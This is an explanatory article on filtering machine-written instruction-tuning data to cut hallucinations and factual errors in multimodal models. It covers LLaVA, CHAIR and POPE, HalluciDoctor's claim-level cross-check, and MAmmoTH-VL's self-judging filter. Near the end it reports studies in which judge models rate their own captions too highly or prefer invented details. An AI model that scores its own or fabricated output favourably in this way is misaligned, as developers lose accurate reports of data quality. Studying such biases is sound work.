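# Filtering instruction-tuning data to reduce hallucinated and factually wrong responses in multimodal models

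## How false responses enter the training data and what a filter can do about them

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, and sometimes video or audio, alongside text and answers in text. Developers teach it to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about what a camera shows by training it on large collections of instruction-response pairs. Each pair contains an image, an instruction or question about it, and a response for the model to imitate. Other models wrote many of these responses, and some are false. For example, a response may mention an object that isn't in the image or get a colour or date wrong, and a model trained on it can learn to make the same errors. The collections contain millions of pairs, too many to check by hand, so developers have built automatic filters that inspect each response before training and delete or repair the ones that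 look wrong.

### What supervised fine-tuning teaches

LLaVA, an open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is a simple example of the usual design. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, Z. A projection, in LLaVA a single matrix W, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words, giving H = W·Z. The language model then takes H and the words of the question as one sequence and produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

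Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, they used 595,000 captioned images and adjusted only W, so that it would convert visual features into a form the language model could use. The second stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given responses to given instructions. In this stage they used 158,000 instruction-response pairs and updated both W and the language model.

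One of those pairs will serve as an example. The photograph shows people packing luggage into a vehicle in an underground car park. The instruction asks what type of vehicle it is, and the response is that the image features a black sport utility vehicle (SUV). During SFT the model computes the probability of that response as a product over its tokens:

p(response | image, instruction) = ∏ p(tokenᵢ | image, instruction, earlier tokens)

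Training changes the weights so that this number rises. Only the tokens of the response count towards the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

The training loss does not depend on whether the response is true. Suppose the response had called the black SUV red, and the model, given the image, assigned a probability of 0.9 to "black" and 0.02 to "red". The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so the loss would be about 0.1 for the true word and 3.9 for the false one. The better the model already recognises the colour, the more strongly a false response pushes it toward the wrong word. This may also affect how the model describes other photographs, because it may learn to rely less on the image when choosing a colour word.

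### Why machines wrote the responses

Writing such pairs by hand is slow, and according to the survey *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), no strong multimodal model was publicly available to write them when work on LLaVA began. Liu and colleagues therefore used a text-only version of GPT-4. They took photographs from COCO, a public collection in which people have captioned the images and marked the objects, and gave GPT-4 the captions and a list of boxes in place of each image. A box is the name of an object with four numbers for its position in the frame. The car park photograph came with five captions and twelve boxes.

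The prompt instructed GPT-4 to answer as though it were looking at the image. GPT-4 had to ask only questions it could answer confidently, but also include some about background knowledge, and give detailed reasoning to make its answers more convincing. The resulting dataset, LLaVA-Instruct, contains 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers that involve reasoning. Apart from the COCO annotations, the only human-written material was a handful of examples for GPT-4 to follow.

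Captions are short, and boxes carry no colours, materials or printed words, which leaves a fluent writer a good deal to fill in. The long description of the car park puts a backpack near the SUV's left rear wheel, although neither the captions nor the boxes locate a wheel. It also counts two backpacks and two suitcases. One of the backpack boxes and one of the suitcase boxes have nearly identical coordinates, so a single bag with two labels has probably become two bags. *To See is to Believe* (2023) shows plainer failures in LLaVA's data, with wrong answers about colour and location. (The team behind HalluciDoctor, a filter from the following year, measured how common such errors are.)

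*To See is to Believe* addressed this by having GPT-4V, which accepts images, write the responses. That removes the most obvious cause of error, but models given the image also make mistakes. In *OmniHallu* (2026), whose test set includes image descriptions by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 39.2% of the outputs on comprehension tasks contained a hallucination.

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, compared five early models on COCO images. When asked for a short caption, LLaVA mentioned an absent object in 32.7% of its captions. InstructBLIP, which had learned from shorter responses in a wide range of public datasets, did so in 3.7%. Li and colleagues suggest machine-written instructions as a possible reason for the difference, but the comparison can't confirm this because LLaVA's captions averaged 64 words and InstructBLIP's under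 nine, and a longer caption has more room for error. They also found that, for four of the models, roughly half of the invented objects were among the ten most common in COCO, which hints that even correct responses may cause some hallucination through the objects they mention most often.

### Hallucinations and factual errors

Here, a hallucination is content in a response that the image does not support. If a response about the car park mentions a dog beside the luggage when there is no dog, it contains an object hallucination. To catch it, a judge (a model that gives a verdict or a score on a pair) has to search the whole image, because checking only part of it cannot rule out a dog. Calling the SUV red when it is not is an attribute hallucination, which the judge can catch only by finding the SUV and examining it closely. Saying that the people are inside the SUV when they are standing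 outside it is a relation hallucination. A tool that only detects objects would miss this error, because every object in the response is in the image.

A factual error is a false statement about the world that nobody could check from the image alone. If the response adds that SUV is short for "standard urban van", the judge needs knowledge, either from its own training or from a reference work, to catch the error. Some claims require checking against both the image and outside knowledge. In one of the test questions that Liu and colleagues set for LLaVA, the model has to name a restaurant from a photograph of a bowl of ramen. To verify the answer, a judge must notice a visual clue and also know what it means.

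Papers define "hallucination" differently. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, also counts conflicts with objective knowledge as hallucinations. Separating hallucinations from factual errors makes it easier to see why a filter can be good at catching one and nearly useless at catching the other.

### Scores, thresholds and the fate of a rejected pair

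A response-side filter inspects the response in each pair and decides what to do with it. In its basic form, it has a scoring function and a threshold. The function takes the image, instruction and response and returns a score, s. The filter keeps the pair in the training set if s is at or above the threshold and removes it otherwise. A judge that outputs only "correct" or "incorrect" also fits this form, with scores of 1 and 0.

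The simplest way to handle a rejected pair is to delete it, but this also discards the image and the question. A developer can instead keep both and use a model to correct the response, for example by changing "red" to "black", though the model may add a new error. Another option is to rank all the pairs by score and keep a fixed share from the top. The quality of the result then depends heavily on how many pairs were good to begin with. If 80,000 of 100,000 pairs are correct, keeping the top 50,000 discards at least 30,000 correct pairs. If only 30,000 are correct, it keeps at least 20,000 wrong ones.

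Preference training, unlike all of these, keeps bad responses in the data. It pairs each with a better response to the same instruction and teaches the model to favour the better one.

In a hypothetical dataset of 100,000 pairs, 20% are wrong. The judge catches 80% of the wrong pairs but also rejects 10% of the correct ones, an error known as false rejection. The filter therefore deletes 16,000 wrong pairs and 8,000 correct ones, a third of all deletions. It keeps 76,000 pairs, a retention rate of 76%, and lowers the share of wrong pairs from 20% to 5.3% (4,000 pairs).

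Changing one rate at a time gives the following.

| What changes | Pairs kept | Wrong among those kept | Correct pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76,000 | 5.3% | 8,000 |
| Judge catches 90% of wrong pairs | 74,000 | 2.7% | 8,000 |
| Judge catches 60% of wrong pairs | 80,000 | 10.0% | 8,000 |
| Judge rejects 5% of right pairs | 80,000 | 5.0% | 4,000 |
| Judge rejects 20% of right pairs | 68,000 | 5.9% | 16,000 |
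| Only 5% of pairs are wrong at the start | 86,500 | 1.2% | 9,500 |

The purity of the filtered set depends mainly on the catch rate, and false rejection has little effect on it. Before filtering, there is one wrong pair for every four right ones, so the odds of a pair being wrong are 0.25. The filter multiplies those odds by the share of wrong pairs it misses divided by the share of right pairs it keeps, here 0.2/0.9. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% halves the numerator, while doubling false rejection from 10% to 20% only lowers the denominator from 0.9 to 0.8.

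False rejection reduces the amount and variety of the remaining data. The last row of the table shows the same judge applied to cleaner data, where 70% of the pairs it deletes are correct. A developer usually can't set the two rates separately, because a stricter threshold tends to raise both.

An average of 10% can also hide uneven losses. Suppose that a tenth of the correct pairs concern charts, and that the judge wrongly rejects 55% of those but only 5% of everything else. The overall rate is still 10% and the total loss is still 8,000, but the filter has removed more than half of the correct chart examples. This reduces coverage, the range of tasks, image types and knowledge in the retained data. A model trained on that data (the student model) may then get worse at charts for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of its training examples.

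### CHAIR and POPE

Whether the student hallucinates less is a separate question from whether its data became cleaner, and researchers have long answered it with two tests.

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. A program goes through a description, picks out the words for any of 80 COCO object types (allowing for synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person) and compares them with the objects known to be in the image. The list of known objects combines the COCO labels with the objects that people named in their captions, because each source leaves things out. There are two scores, and lower is better for both:

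- CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned
- CHAIRs = descriptions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all descriptions

In an example from Rohrbach and colleagues, one model describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image contains no bench. One of the three objects it mentions is hallucinated, so CHAIRi is 0.33, and CHAIRs is 1 because the only description contains an error. A second model mentions just the woman and the phone. Across both descriptions, one of five object mentions is hallucinated and one of two descriptions contains an error, so CHAIRi is 0.2 and CHAIRs is 0.5.

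CHAIR would catch the dog in the car park but miss the red SUV, the people seated inside it, the "standard urban van" and any other invented object outside the 80 types. Its scores also depend on the wording of the prompt and the length of the answer. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the average length rose from 64 words to 91 and CHAIRs rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Researchers now often ask for long answers, as in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), which allows up to 512 tokens for a detailed description. A student can still lower its score by writing less, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of the objects in the image that the description mentions.

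POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) uses yes-or-no questions instead of free text. Li and colleagues chose 500 COCO images and wrote six questions for each, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Three are about objects in the image and three are about absent ones, which makes 3,000 questions. The three versions of POPE differ in how the absent objects are picked: at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image. The last version, called adversarial, is generally the hardest.

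The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects to which the model says "yes"):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) reports that Ovis2-8B, on the adversarial version, answered "yes" for 1,290 of the 1,500 present objects and 132 of the 1,500 absent ones. Its precision is 1,290/1,422, or 90.7%, its recall is 1,290/1,500, or 86.0%, and its F1 is 88.3%. A model that always answers "yes" has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7%, so an F1 in the high sixties can mean that a model doesn't distinguish present objects from absent ones at all. Early LLaVA scored between 67% and 69%, and it answered "yes" at least 95% of the time.

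POPE tests only whether objects named in the question are present, so it doesn't measure what a model would mention unprompted in a long description. Its labels are also unreliable. Neuhaus and Hein checked them by hand and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. With corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first to tenth of 17 models on average F1, and the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. *SpecLook* (2026), which presents a method for deciding where in an image a model should look, reports that of 234 answers marked wrong under POPE's original labels, 137 were right under the corrected labels and 41 were removed as ambiguous. A gain of about a point on POPE is therefore weak evidence that a filter worked.

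### Newer tests and the position in 2026

Many models already get more than 90% of POPE's questions right, and Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding DASH-B, which has the same format but harder questions about absent objects. Other tests cover more than objects. *KnowHal* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has 1,800 questions on entities, attributes, relations and knowledge. Knowledge questions were the hardest for nearly every model, and most models did much worse when a question rested on a false premise. The OmniHallu test set has 10,000 samples across images, video and audio, and also covers errors about events.

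Leading models still make elementary visual mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less there than on text. The test consists of questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so error rates in everyday use should be lower.

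When a filter checks a response against an image, the judge is usually a multimodal model itself, so it is likely to miss errors where its own perception is weak. Counting may be the weakest area. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, accuracy on counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%. Before GPT-6 Astra was added to the comparison, all eight models had answered 461 of the 2,876 questions incorrectly in all three runs. On questions like those, a developer would have gained little by switching judges or pooling several.

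## HalluciDoctor: checking each claim in a description and removing the false ones

A long description often mixes true and false claims, so deleting the whole pair throws away correct text. If each sentence had a 28% chance of mentioning an absent object, independently of the others, a five-sentence description would have about an 81% chance of mentioning at least one. A filter that deleted every such pair would discard about four in five descriptions. *HalluciDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024, instead splits a response into small claims, checks each one against the image and removes those that fail.

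### How the cross-check works

A scene graph parser first turns the description into a list of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. ChatGPT uses the description and this list to write one question per claim, worded so that the claim would be the answer. Three multimodal models (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4) then answer each question from the image, without seeing the description. The idea is that models tend to agree about things that are in an image and contradict each other about things that aren't.

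BEM, a small language model that judges whether two answers to a question mean the same thing, compares each model's answer with the original claim and returns a score, B, between 0 and 1. This allows "loading bags" to match "packing luggage". The average over the models is the claim's consistency score:

ConScoreᵢ = (1/m) × Σₓ B(aᵢ, aᵢˣ | qᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the claim, qᵢ is the question about it, aᵢˣ is the answer from model x, and m is the number of models. A claim that scores under 0.5 counts as a hallucination. ChatGPT then receives the description and a list of the hallucinated phrases, and rewrites the description without them.

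Suppose a response about the car park photograph reads: "People are packing luggage into a red SUV. A dog sits beside the suitcases, and a fire extinguisher hangs on the wall." Suppose also that the SUV is black, that there is no dog, and that the extinguisher is real but small. With invented answers and scores, the check might go like this:

| Claim | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | ConScore | Result |
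|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are packing luggage | loading bags (0.95) | packing a car (0.90) | putting cases in a vehicle (0.94) | 0.93 | keep |
| The SUV is red | black (0.02) | black (0.02) | dark grey (0.05) | 0.03 | cut |
| A dog is beside the suitcases | nothing (0.03) | a dog (0.97) | a cat (0.08) | 0.36 | cut |
| A fire extinguisher is on the wall | a pipe (0.10) | a fire extinguisher (0.97) | a red object (0.22) | 0.43 | cut |

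The repaired response would be "People are packing luggage into an SUV." This removes both false claims, but also the true claim about the extinguisher, because only one of the three models detected it. The response also no longer gives a colour, even though two models answered "black", because ChatGPT is prompted to remove wrong phrases without replacing them. This keeps ChatGPT from adding new errors, but the student model doesn't learn the right colour from this pair.

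Another problem is that the three judges' votes are less independent than they look. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes MiniGPT-4 as built on BLIP-2, and InstructBLIP as starting from BLIP-2's pretrained weights. An object that BLIP-2 tends to miss may well fail the check even when it is in the image.

Some errors never get a proper check at all. The prompt for writing questions rules out "How many", so numbers get no direct test. A scene graph also has no natural place for a factual error such as the "standard urban van", or for a faulty step in an argument, and nearly half of LLaVA's pairs are reasoning answers. (EVIAN, a later filter, splits a response by type of statement.)

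### The audit of LLaVA's data

Yu and colleagues measured errors in the data by extending CHAIR from objects to relations and attributes. Each of the three scores is the share of sentences with at least one error of that kind. The relation and attribute scores cover only objects that are in the image, so an invented dog beside a suitcase counts as an object error but not also as a relation error.

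HalluciDoctor applied these scores before and after repair to LLaVA's 158,000 pairs and the 3,500 pairs used to tune MiniGPT-4.

| Data | Object errors | Relation errors | Attribute errors | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 28.1% | 36.0% | 33.7% | 96.1 |
| LLaVA, repaired | 8.3% | 20.7% | 17.1% | 87.8 |
| MiniGPT-4's data | 22.6% | 35.6% | 31.6% | 70.8 |
| MiniGPT-4's data, repaired | 13.3% | 21.7% | 23.8% | 61.8 |

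These percentages are estimates, because other models supplied many of the labels. People had marked the objects in COCO images, but not most of their attributes and relations. Yu and colleagues added objects using GroundingDINO, a detector that looks for objects named in text. To decide whether an attribute or relation was present, they used BLIP, which scores how well a text fits an image. A correct mention of a spoon counts as a hallucination if the detector overlooks the spoon, and a wrong colour goes uncounted if BLIP accepts it. Yu and colleagues don't report how often either kind of error happened, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

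The fall after repair is even harder to interpret. BLIP is the predecessor of BLIP-2, and all three judges are based on BLIP-2, so the audit and the filter may make the same mistakes. If these models tend to miss a true detail, the audit would count it as an error before the repair and count its deletion as an improvement.

Better evidence comes from a small human evaluation of 200 instructions from each version of the data. The repaired data scored a total of 451 for accuracy, against 371 for the original, and almost the same for quality, with 405 against 412. The gain in accuracy is therefore probably real, even if the exact error rates aren't reliable.

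Repair kept all 158,000 pairs but made the responses 8.6% shorter on average. Yu and colleagues don't specify whether they measured length in words or tokens. Cutting 8.6% of the text at random would have lowered the error rates only slightly, so most of the drop must come from which text was cut. In one published example, repair edited a description of a girl reading in a purple living room, removing the mention of a bird perched near the top of the scene, the positions of two chairs and the word "living".

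### What happened to the trained models

Yu and colleagues then trained two models, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl, each with 7 billion parameters, and changed only the instruction data. They prompted each model for detailed descriptions of 500 images that appear in both COCO and Visual Genome, a collection in which people have labelled many regions, attributes and relations. They measured general ability with MME, a test with yes-or-no questions on 14 perception and cognition tasks, where a higher total is better.

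The two new versions of the training data are LLaVA+, which is the repaired data, and LLaVA++, which is the repaired data plus some artificial examples. In the table, the three error columns give the share of sentences with an error. The overall score is the average of those three figures and the three matching figures for individual mentions, which are much lower.

| Student and data | Object | Relation | Attribute | Overall | MME |
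|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, LLaVA | 35.0% | 34.8% | 26.3% | 21.73% | 1,149 |
| MiniGPT-4, LLaVA+ | 19.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% | 13.75% | 1,207 |
| MiniGPT-4, LLaVA++ | 16.6% | 17.1% | 20.3% | 12.03% | 1,276 |
| mPLUG-Owl, LLaVA | 32.6% | 32.0% | 29.1% | 20.77% | 1,243 |
| mPLUG-Owl, LLaVA+ | 22.2% | 21.1% | 24.2% | 15.03% | 1,325 |
| mPLUG-Owl, LLaVA++ | 19.3% | 17.6% | 16.5% | 12.00% | 1,417 |

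The paper's headline result is a 44.6% reduction in MiniGPT-4's hallucinations, from 21.73% to 12.03%, with the artificial examples included. Cleaning alone lowered MiniGPT-4's score to 13.75%, a reduction of about 37%, and lowered mPLUG-Owl's by about 28%. Both models also did better on MME, so removing the false claims did not reduce their general ability as MME measures it.

The artificial examples address a different cause of hallucination. Cars and roads often appear together, so a model may learn to mention a car whenever an image shows a road, even if every training response is true. To weaken such links, Yu and colleagues added objects that the cross-check had flagged as hallucinated to scenes where they seldom occur. For each hallucinated object, they gave more weight to objects in the dataset that rarely appear with it. They gave less weight to objects that rarely appear with its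 usual companion, which keeps the scene plausible. An image generator then produced the hallucinated object, a language model chose its position and size, and the researchers added a true sentence about it to the response. For instance, a clock might appear on the wall of a room with a cat.

On the version of POPE that asks about common objects, training on the cleaned data raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy from 65.6% to 74.0% and its F1 from 71.7% to 75.3%. But the model also became more cautious and missed more objects that were present. These scores imply that it wrongly said "yes" for about 56% of absent objects before cleaning and 31% after, while its correct "yes" answers for present objects fell from about 87% to 79%.

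### Why cleaning did not bring the model back to its starting point

According to Yu and colleagues, MiniGPT-4 had an overall hallucination score of 9.23% before tuning on LLaVA's data. Tuning on the original pairs raised this by 12.5 points. Cleaning the pairs first reduced that increase by about 8 points, but the model still hallucinated more than it had before tuning.

The original model did worse on MME, though, with a total of 539, less than half of what it reached after training on LLaVA's data. Instruction data teaches a model to answer questions and describe scenes in detail, and a model that attempts more has more chances to be wrong. Cleaning can remove false examples from that data, but it can't improve the model's ability to perceive images. The repaired data also still had relation errors in about a fifth of its sentences, by the paper's estimate.

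The 9.23% may count only individual mentions, which would make it not comparable with the overall scores. Elsewhere in the paper, MiniGPT-4 trained on its own 3,500 pairs scores 9.2% when counting individual mentions and 23.7% when counting sentences. If the 9.23% also counts mentions, the comparable figures would be 11.4% after training on LLaVA and 6.8% after training on LLaVA+, and cleaning would have taken the model below its starting score. But the MME totals in the two places differ (539 and 849), so the results may come from different versions of the model, and the paper doesn't make clear which measure the 9.23% uses.

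### Setting the threshold

Yu and colleagues repaired the data at five thresholds and trained MiniGPT-4 on each version.

| Threshold | Hallucination score | MME |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 21.7% | 1,148.9 |
| 0.1 | 19.9% | 1,153.2 |
| 0.3 | 16.1% | 1,178.6 |
| 0.5 | 13.8% | 1,207.2 |
| 0.7 | 14.2% | 1,012.9 |
| 0.9 | 13.6% | 739.1 |

Up to a threshold of 0.5, stricter filtering improved both scores. Above 0.5, hallucination hardly changed, but the MME score collapsed. If each answer either fully matched the claim or didn't match at all, a claim would need support from two of the three models at a threshold of 0.5, and from all three at 0.7. Because these models are weak judges, requiring all three to agree removes a lot of true content. Yu and colleagues suggest that at high thresholds the filter removed almost every claim.

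A developer who looked only at the hallucination score would have chosen 0.9, the worst setting for general ability. The best threshold also depends on the judges, so developers cannot carry 0.5 over to newer models.

### Two rivals from the same year

LRV-Instruction, a dataset introduced by Liu, Lin and colleagues, adds new instruction-response pairs rather than changing existing responses. GPT-4 wrote more than 400,000 instructions from Visual Genome's labels, and many of them contain a deliberate falsehood. Some mention an absent object, some give a real object the wrong attribute, and others change a name, date or event. The response has to reject the false premise. These instructions target early models' tendency to answer "yes" to nearly everything, which cleaning descriptions would not fix. The balance of positive and negative instructions matters, because a model trained only on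 negative ones got 10% of the positive questions right, compared with 92% for an even mix.

LRV-Instruction also contained errors. Its filtering removed answers longer than 30 words and questions about facial expressions, but did not check each answer against the image. Ten experts examined a sample of 500 pairs and found 85% of the answers acceptable.

In the HalluciDoctor experiments, MiniGPT-4 trained on LRV-Instruction had an overall hallucination score of 17.5%, better than with LLaVA's data but worse than with LLaVA+. For mPLUG-Owl, LRV-Instruction was no better than LLaVA's data. These comparisons deserve some caution because two teams report different MME scores for mPLUG-Owl trained on LRV-Instruction. From the same baseline of 1,243, Liu, Lin and colleagues report a rise to 1,627, while Yu and colleagues report 1,273. The higher figure would put LRV-Instruction above even LLaVA++.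 Yu and colleagues trained with limited computing power, so differences in the training set-up may explain the gap.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *VIGC*, tried to correct errors while generating the data. They reasoned that a model writing a long answer relies more and more on its earlier words and less on the image. Their model first generates a question and answer from an image, then discards the answer and writes a new one sentence by sentence. Before each sentence, it extracts new visual features from the image, guided by the question and the text so far.

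Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of the correction step. LLaVA-7B scored 81.0 on a set of 90 questions graded by GPT-4. Adding 36,000 uncorrected descriptions to its training data raised the score to 81.4, and adding corrected descriptions raised it to 85.8. For conversations and reasoning answers, correction changed the score by only 0.7 points. They say the method does little for these because conversational answers are usually one sentence long and the later parts of reasoning answers depend less on the image.

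Correction can also change what a model learns from a response. In one HalluciDoctor example, the uncorrected description of a cat watching television mentions scattered books and a small bowl. The corrected version omits them and discusses at length how cats enjoy moving images. It probably contains fewer hallucinations, but it also describes less of the room.

On Yu and colleagues' test, VIGC had an overall hallucination score of 13.4%, slightly better than the 13.75% from cleaning LLaVA's data, but its MME total was lower (1,101 against 1,207). HalluciDoctor's clear lead over VIGC on hallucination therefore depends on the artificial examples. The comparison is loose because VIGC changes the model as well as the data.

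### Claim-level checking with current models

All of these results come from 2023, and the judges were far weaker than today's models. Later work still checks small pieces of a response, but it uses different judges and handles failed claims differently. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), GPT-4V scores each sentence for hallucination and makes the smallest revision that would correct it, with a reference answer to help. It can therefore correct a false claim, for example by replacing "red" with "black", whereas HalluciDoctor only removes it. The revised responses then serve as SFT data before a round of preference training.

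Better judges can still leave false claims in the descriptions. In *A Glance Is All You Need*, Jain, Barkur and colleagues (2026) ran CapMAS, a 2025 pipeline that splits image descriptions into claims, verifies them and rewrites the text. The final descriptions averaged 29.3 claims, of which a judge with access to the image and a human-written description found an average of 7.0 false. Jain and colleagues decided against using such descriptions as training targets because a student model would learn the remaining errors along with the detail.

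Some of the remaining disagreement may be over claims that have no clear answer. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), volunteers checked 111 claims from one set of machine-written captions. They judged 78.4% supported by the image and none false, but were uncertain about 19.8%. How a filter treats such claims can matter as much as its accuracy. HalluciDoctor removes a claim when its judges disagree too much. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which uses claim-level checks for reinforcement learning, includes a checking prompt that gives ambiguous claims a separate verdict and does not count them as hallucinations.

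Researchers can now also test the detection step by itself. For *HalDec-Bench* (2026), people marked the hallucinated sentences and phrases in captions from many models. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) uses planted errors in long captions, and refines them against a language model that looks for mistakes without seeing the image. This makes it harder for a detector to succeed by spotting implausible text.

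The closest recent counterpart to HalluciDoctor's cross-check is in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (Qi and Wang, 2026). To train Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on its own mistakes, Qi and Wang generated pairs of yes-or-no questions from human annotations and collected those the model appeared to get wrong. When they examined 100 of these failures by hand, 45 were clear errors by the model, 37 had a wrong stored answer, and 18 were ambiguous.

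Qi and Wang had Claude Sonnet 5, Seed2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash answer every question from the image without seeing the stored answer. They kept a pair only if, for each question, at least two of the three models agreed with the stored answer. On the 100 failures they had examined, this removed 36 of the 37 wrong labels (about 97%) but also rejected 15 of the 45 valid pairs (33%). These figures may overstate the filter's accuracy, because Qi and Wang had used the same 100 cases to calibrate it. Of the full set of 45,430 failures, the filter kept 33.1%.

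The filter made a large difference to the student's accuracy. Qi and Wang trained one version on 12,000 checked pairs and another, in the same way, on 12,000 unchecked pairs. They tested both on 747 new pairs that one of them had labelled by hand. The original model answered both questions correctly for 87.4% of the pairs. Training on unchecked data lowered this to 80.8%, while training on checked data raised it to 92.4%. A version trained on checked pairs drawn at random, without looking for failures, scored 92.0%, so on this test checking the answers mattered much more than choosing difficult questions.

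Training on unchecked data reduced accuracy most on negated questions about absent objects, such as whether there is no toaster in the image. The original model got 88.0% of these pairs right. The model trained on unchecked data got 4.0%, because it had learned to answer from the wording instead of the image. The model trained on checked data also fell, to 65.9%, because few of its training examples were of this kind. These drops did not show up on the version of POPE with corrected labels, where the F1 score was 93.2% for both the original model and the one trained on unchecked data, and 93.0% for the one trained on checked data.

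## MAmmoTH-VL: a model that judges the responses it wrote

HalluciDoctor has three models answer a question about every claim, which takes a lot of compute when a dataset holds millions of long responses. *MAmmoTH-VL* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses much less by having one model, which also wrote most of the responses, check each instruction-response pair once. The model answers "Yes" or "No", and a "No" removes the whole pair.

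### From 153 datasets to 12 million pairs

Guo and colleagues wanted training data that included reasoning, but most public datasets of image questions give only a word or phrase as the answer. They gathered 153 datasets and sorted them into three groups after looking at 1,000 samples from each. They kept 58 datasets with detailed, accurate responses unchanged and marked 60 with short or incomplete responses for rewriting. They dropped the other 35, whose responses they considered too brief or vague to improve.

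This sorting favored detail at least as much as accuracy. The dropped data included the human-written COCO captions, while the data kept unchanged included the GPT-4V responses from *To See is to Believe*.

For caption datasets, a text-only model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, wrote new questions and answers from the captions. For all other datasets, an open multimodal model, InternVL2-Llama3-76B, wrote them from the image and the original question and answer, according to Guo and colleagues' 2024 preprint. The prompts for charts and general questions specified "extensive, expert-level" responses with examples, case studies or hypothetical scenarios, which encouraged the model to go beyond the image.

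One faulty rewrite started from a question about the rightmost value of a green line on a chart about NATO, to which the answer was 64. The new question asked for the average ratings in the United States and Germany. The writer misread an American value as 54 instead of 57 and a German value as 65 instead of 59. It reported averages of 60% for the United States and 61.75% for Germany, and discussed why German support was steadier. The correct averages are 60.75% and 60.25%, so the rewrite wrongly gave Germany the higher average.

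After finding errors like this, especially in charts and in images of text, Guo and colleagues had InternVL2-Llama3-76B check the rewritten pairs. The prompt has three criteria:

- The question relates directly to the image.
- The answer is coherent and fits the question.
- Both reflect what the image depicts.

The judge must answer "Yes" if all three criteria hold and "No" otherwise, with no explanation. Without a score, developers have no threshold to adjust, and a "No" doesn't show which criterion failed. The third criterion covers only what the image depicts, so it does little to make the judge check for factual errors about the wider world.

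A verdict on the whole pair also covers very different faults. Another bad rewrite turned a caption about a phone armband into a sales forecast. Guo and colleagues fault it for being barely related to the image, but its arithmetic is also wrong, since it gives quarterly revenue of about $348,000 when its own sales figures and price come to about $993,000.

### Is checking easier than writing?

Guo and colleagues assume that the model is better at verifying a response than at producing one. This is plausible for some errors, since checking a specific statement is a smaller task than finding every value on a chart and building a long answer around them. The check may well catch a slip or an invented detail. But if the model can't tell 57 from 54 at the resolution it receives, it may make the same mistake when it judges the response.

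Newer work has found cases where models do worse at judging than at answering. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two answers to a question about an image. One example was a question about the name of a park, which the image doesn't show. One answer said that the name wasn't visible, and the other gave an invented name and said it was inscribed on a bench. The model chose the invented name, although it correctly answered that the image doesn't show the name when asked the question directly.

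Zou and colleagues found this preference for informative answers in every judge they tested. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 percentage points lower when the more informative answer was the worse one. Removing the image barely changed how often GPT-4o agreed with human choices, which was 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it.

These judges compared two answers under instructions that also rewarded depth and detail. MAmmoTH-VL's judge receives one answer, and its prompt doesn't mention detail, so the bias may be weaker, but it is still a concern for a dataset whose responses are long and detailed by design. Zou and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge first correct the answers against the image and then compare them with the corrected version. HalluciDoctor's judges avoid part of the problem because they never receive the description they are checking.

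A model may also favour its own writing. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images and then score all 54,000 captions. A model might rate its own captions highly just because they are good, so Koyama and colleagues put the judges' scores on a common scale and compared how different judges rated the same model's captions.

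All 12 models rated their own captions higher than the average judge did. When the judges had no human captions for reference, the gap was 1.08 standard deviations for GPT-4o and 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B, the largest of all. InternVL2.5-8B is a later, much smaller model from the same family as MAmmoTH-VL's judge. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption, which described wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there.

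The standard deviations measure how far a model stood from the other judges, but not how many yes-or-no verdicts would change. The experiment also covered only short captions. Self-preference may be weaker elsewhere. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test for language models, found no strong pattern of it when frontier models graded text responses. MAmmoTH-VL's judge also rejected almost half of the chart responses it had rewritten.

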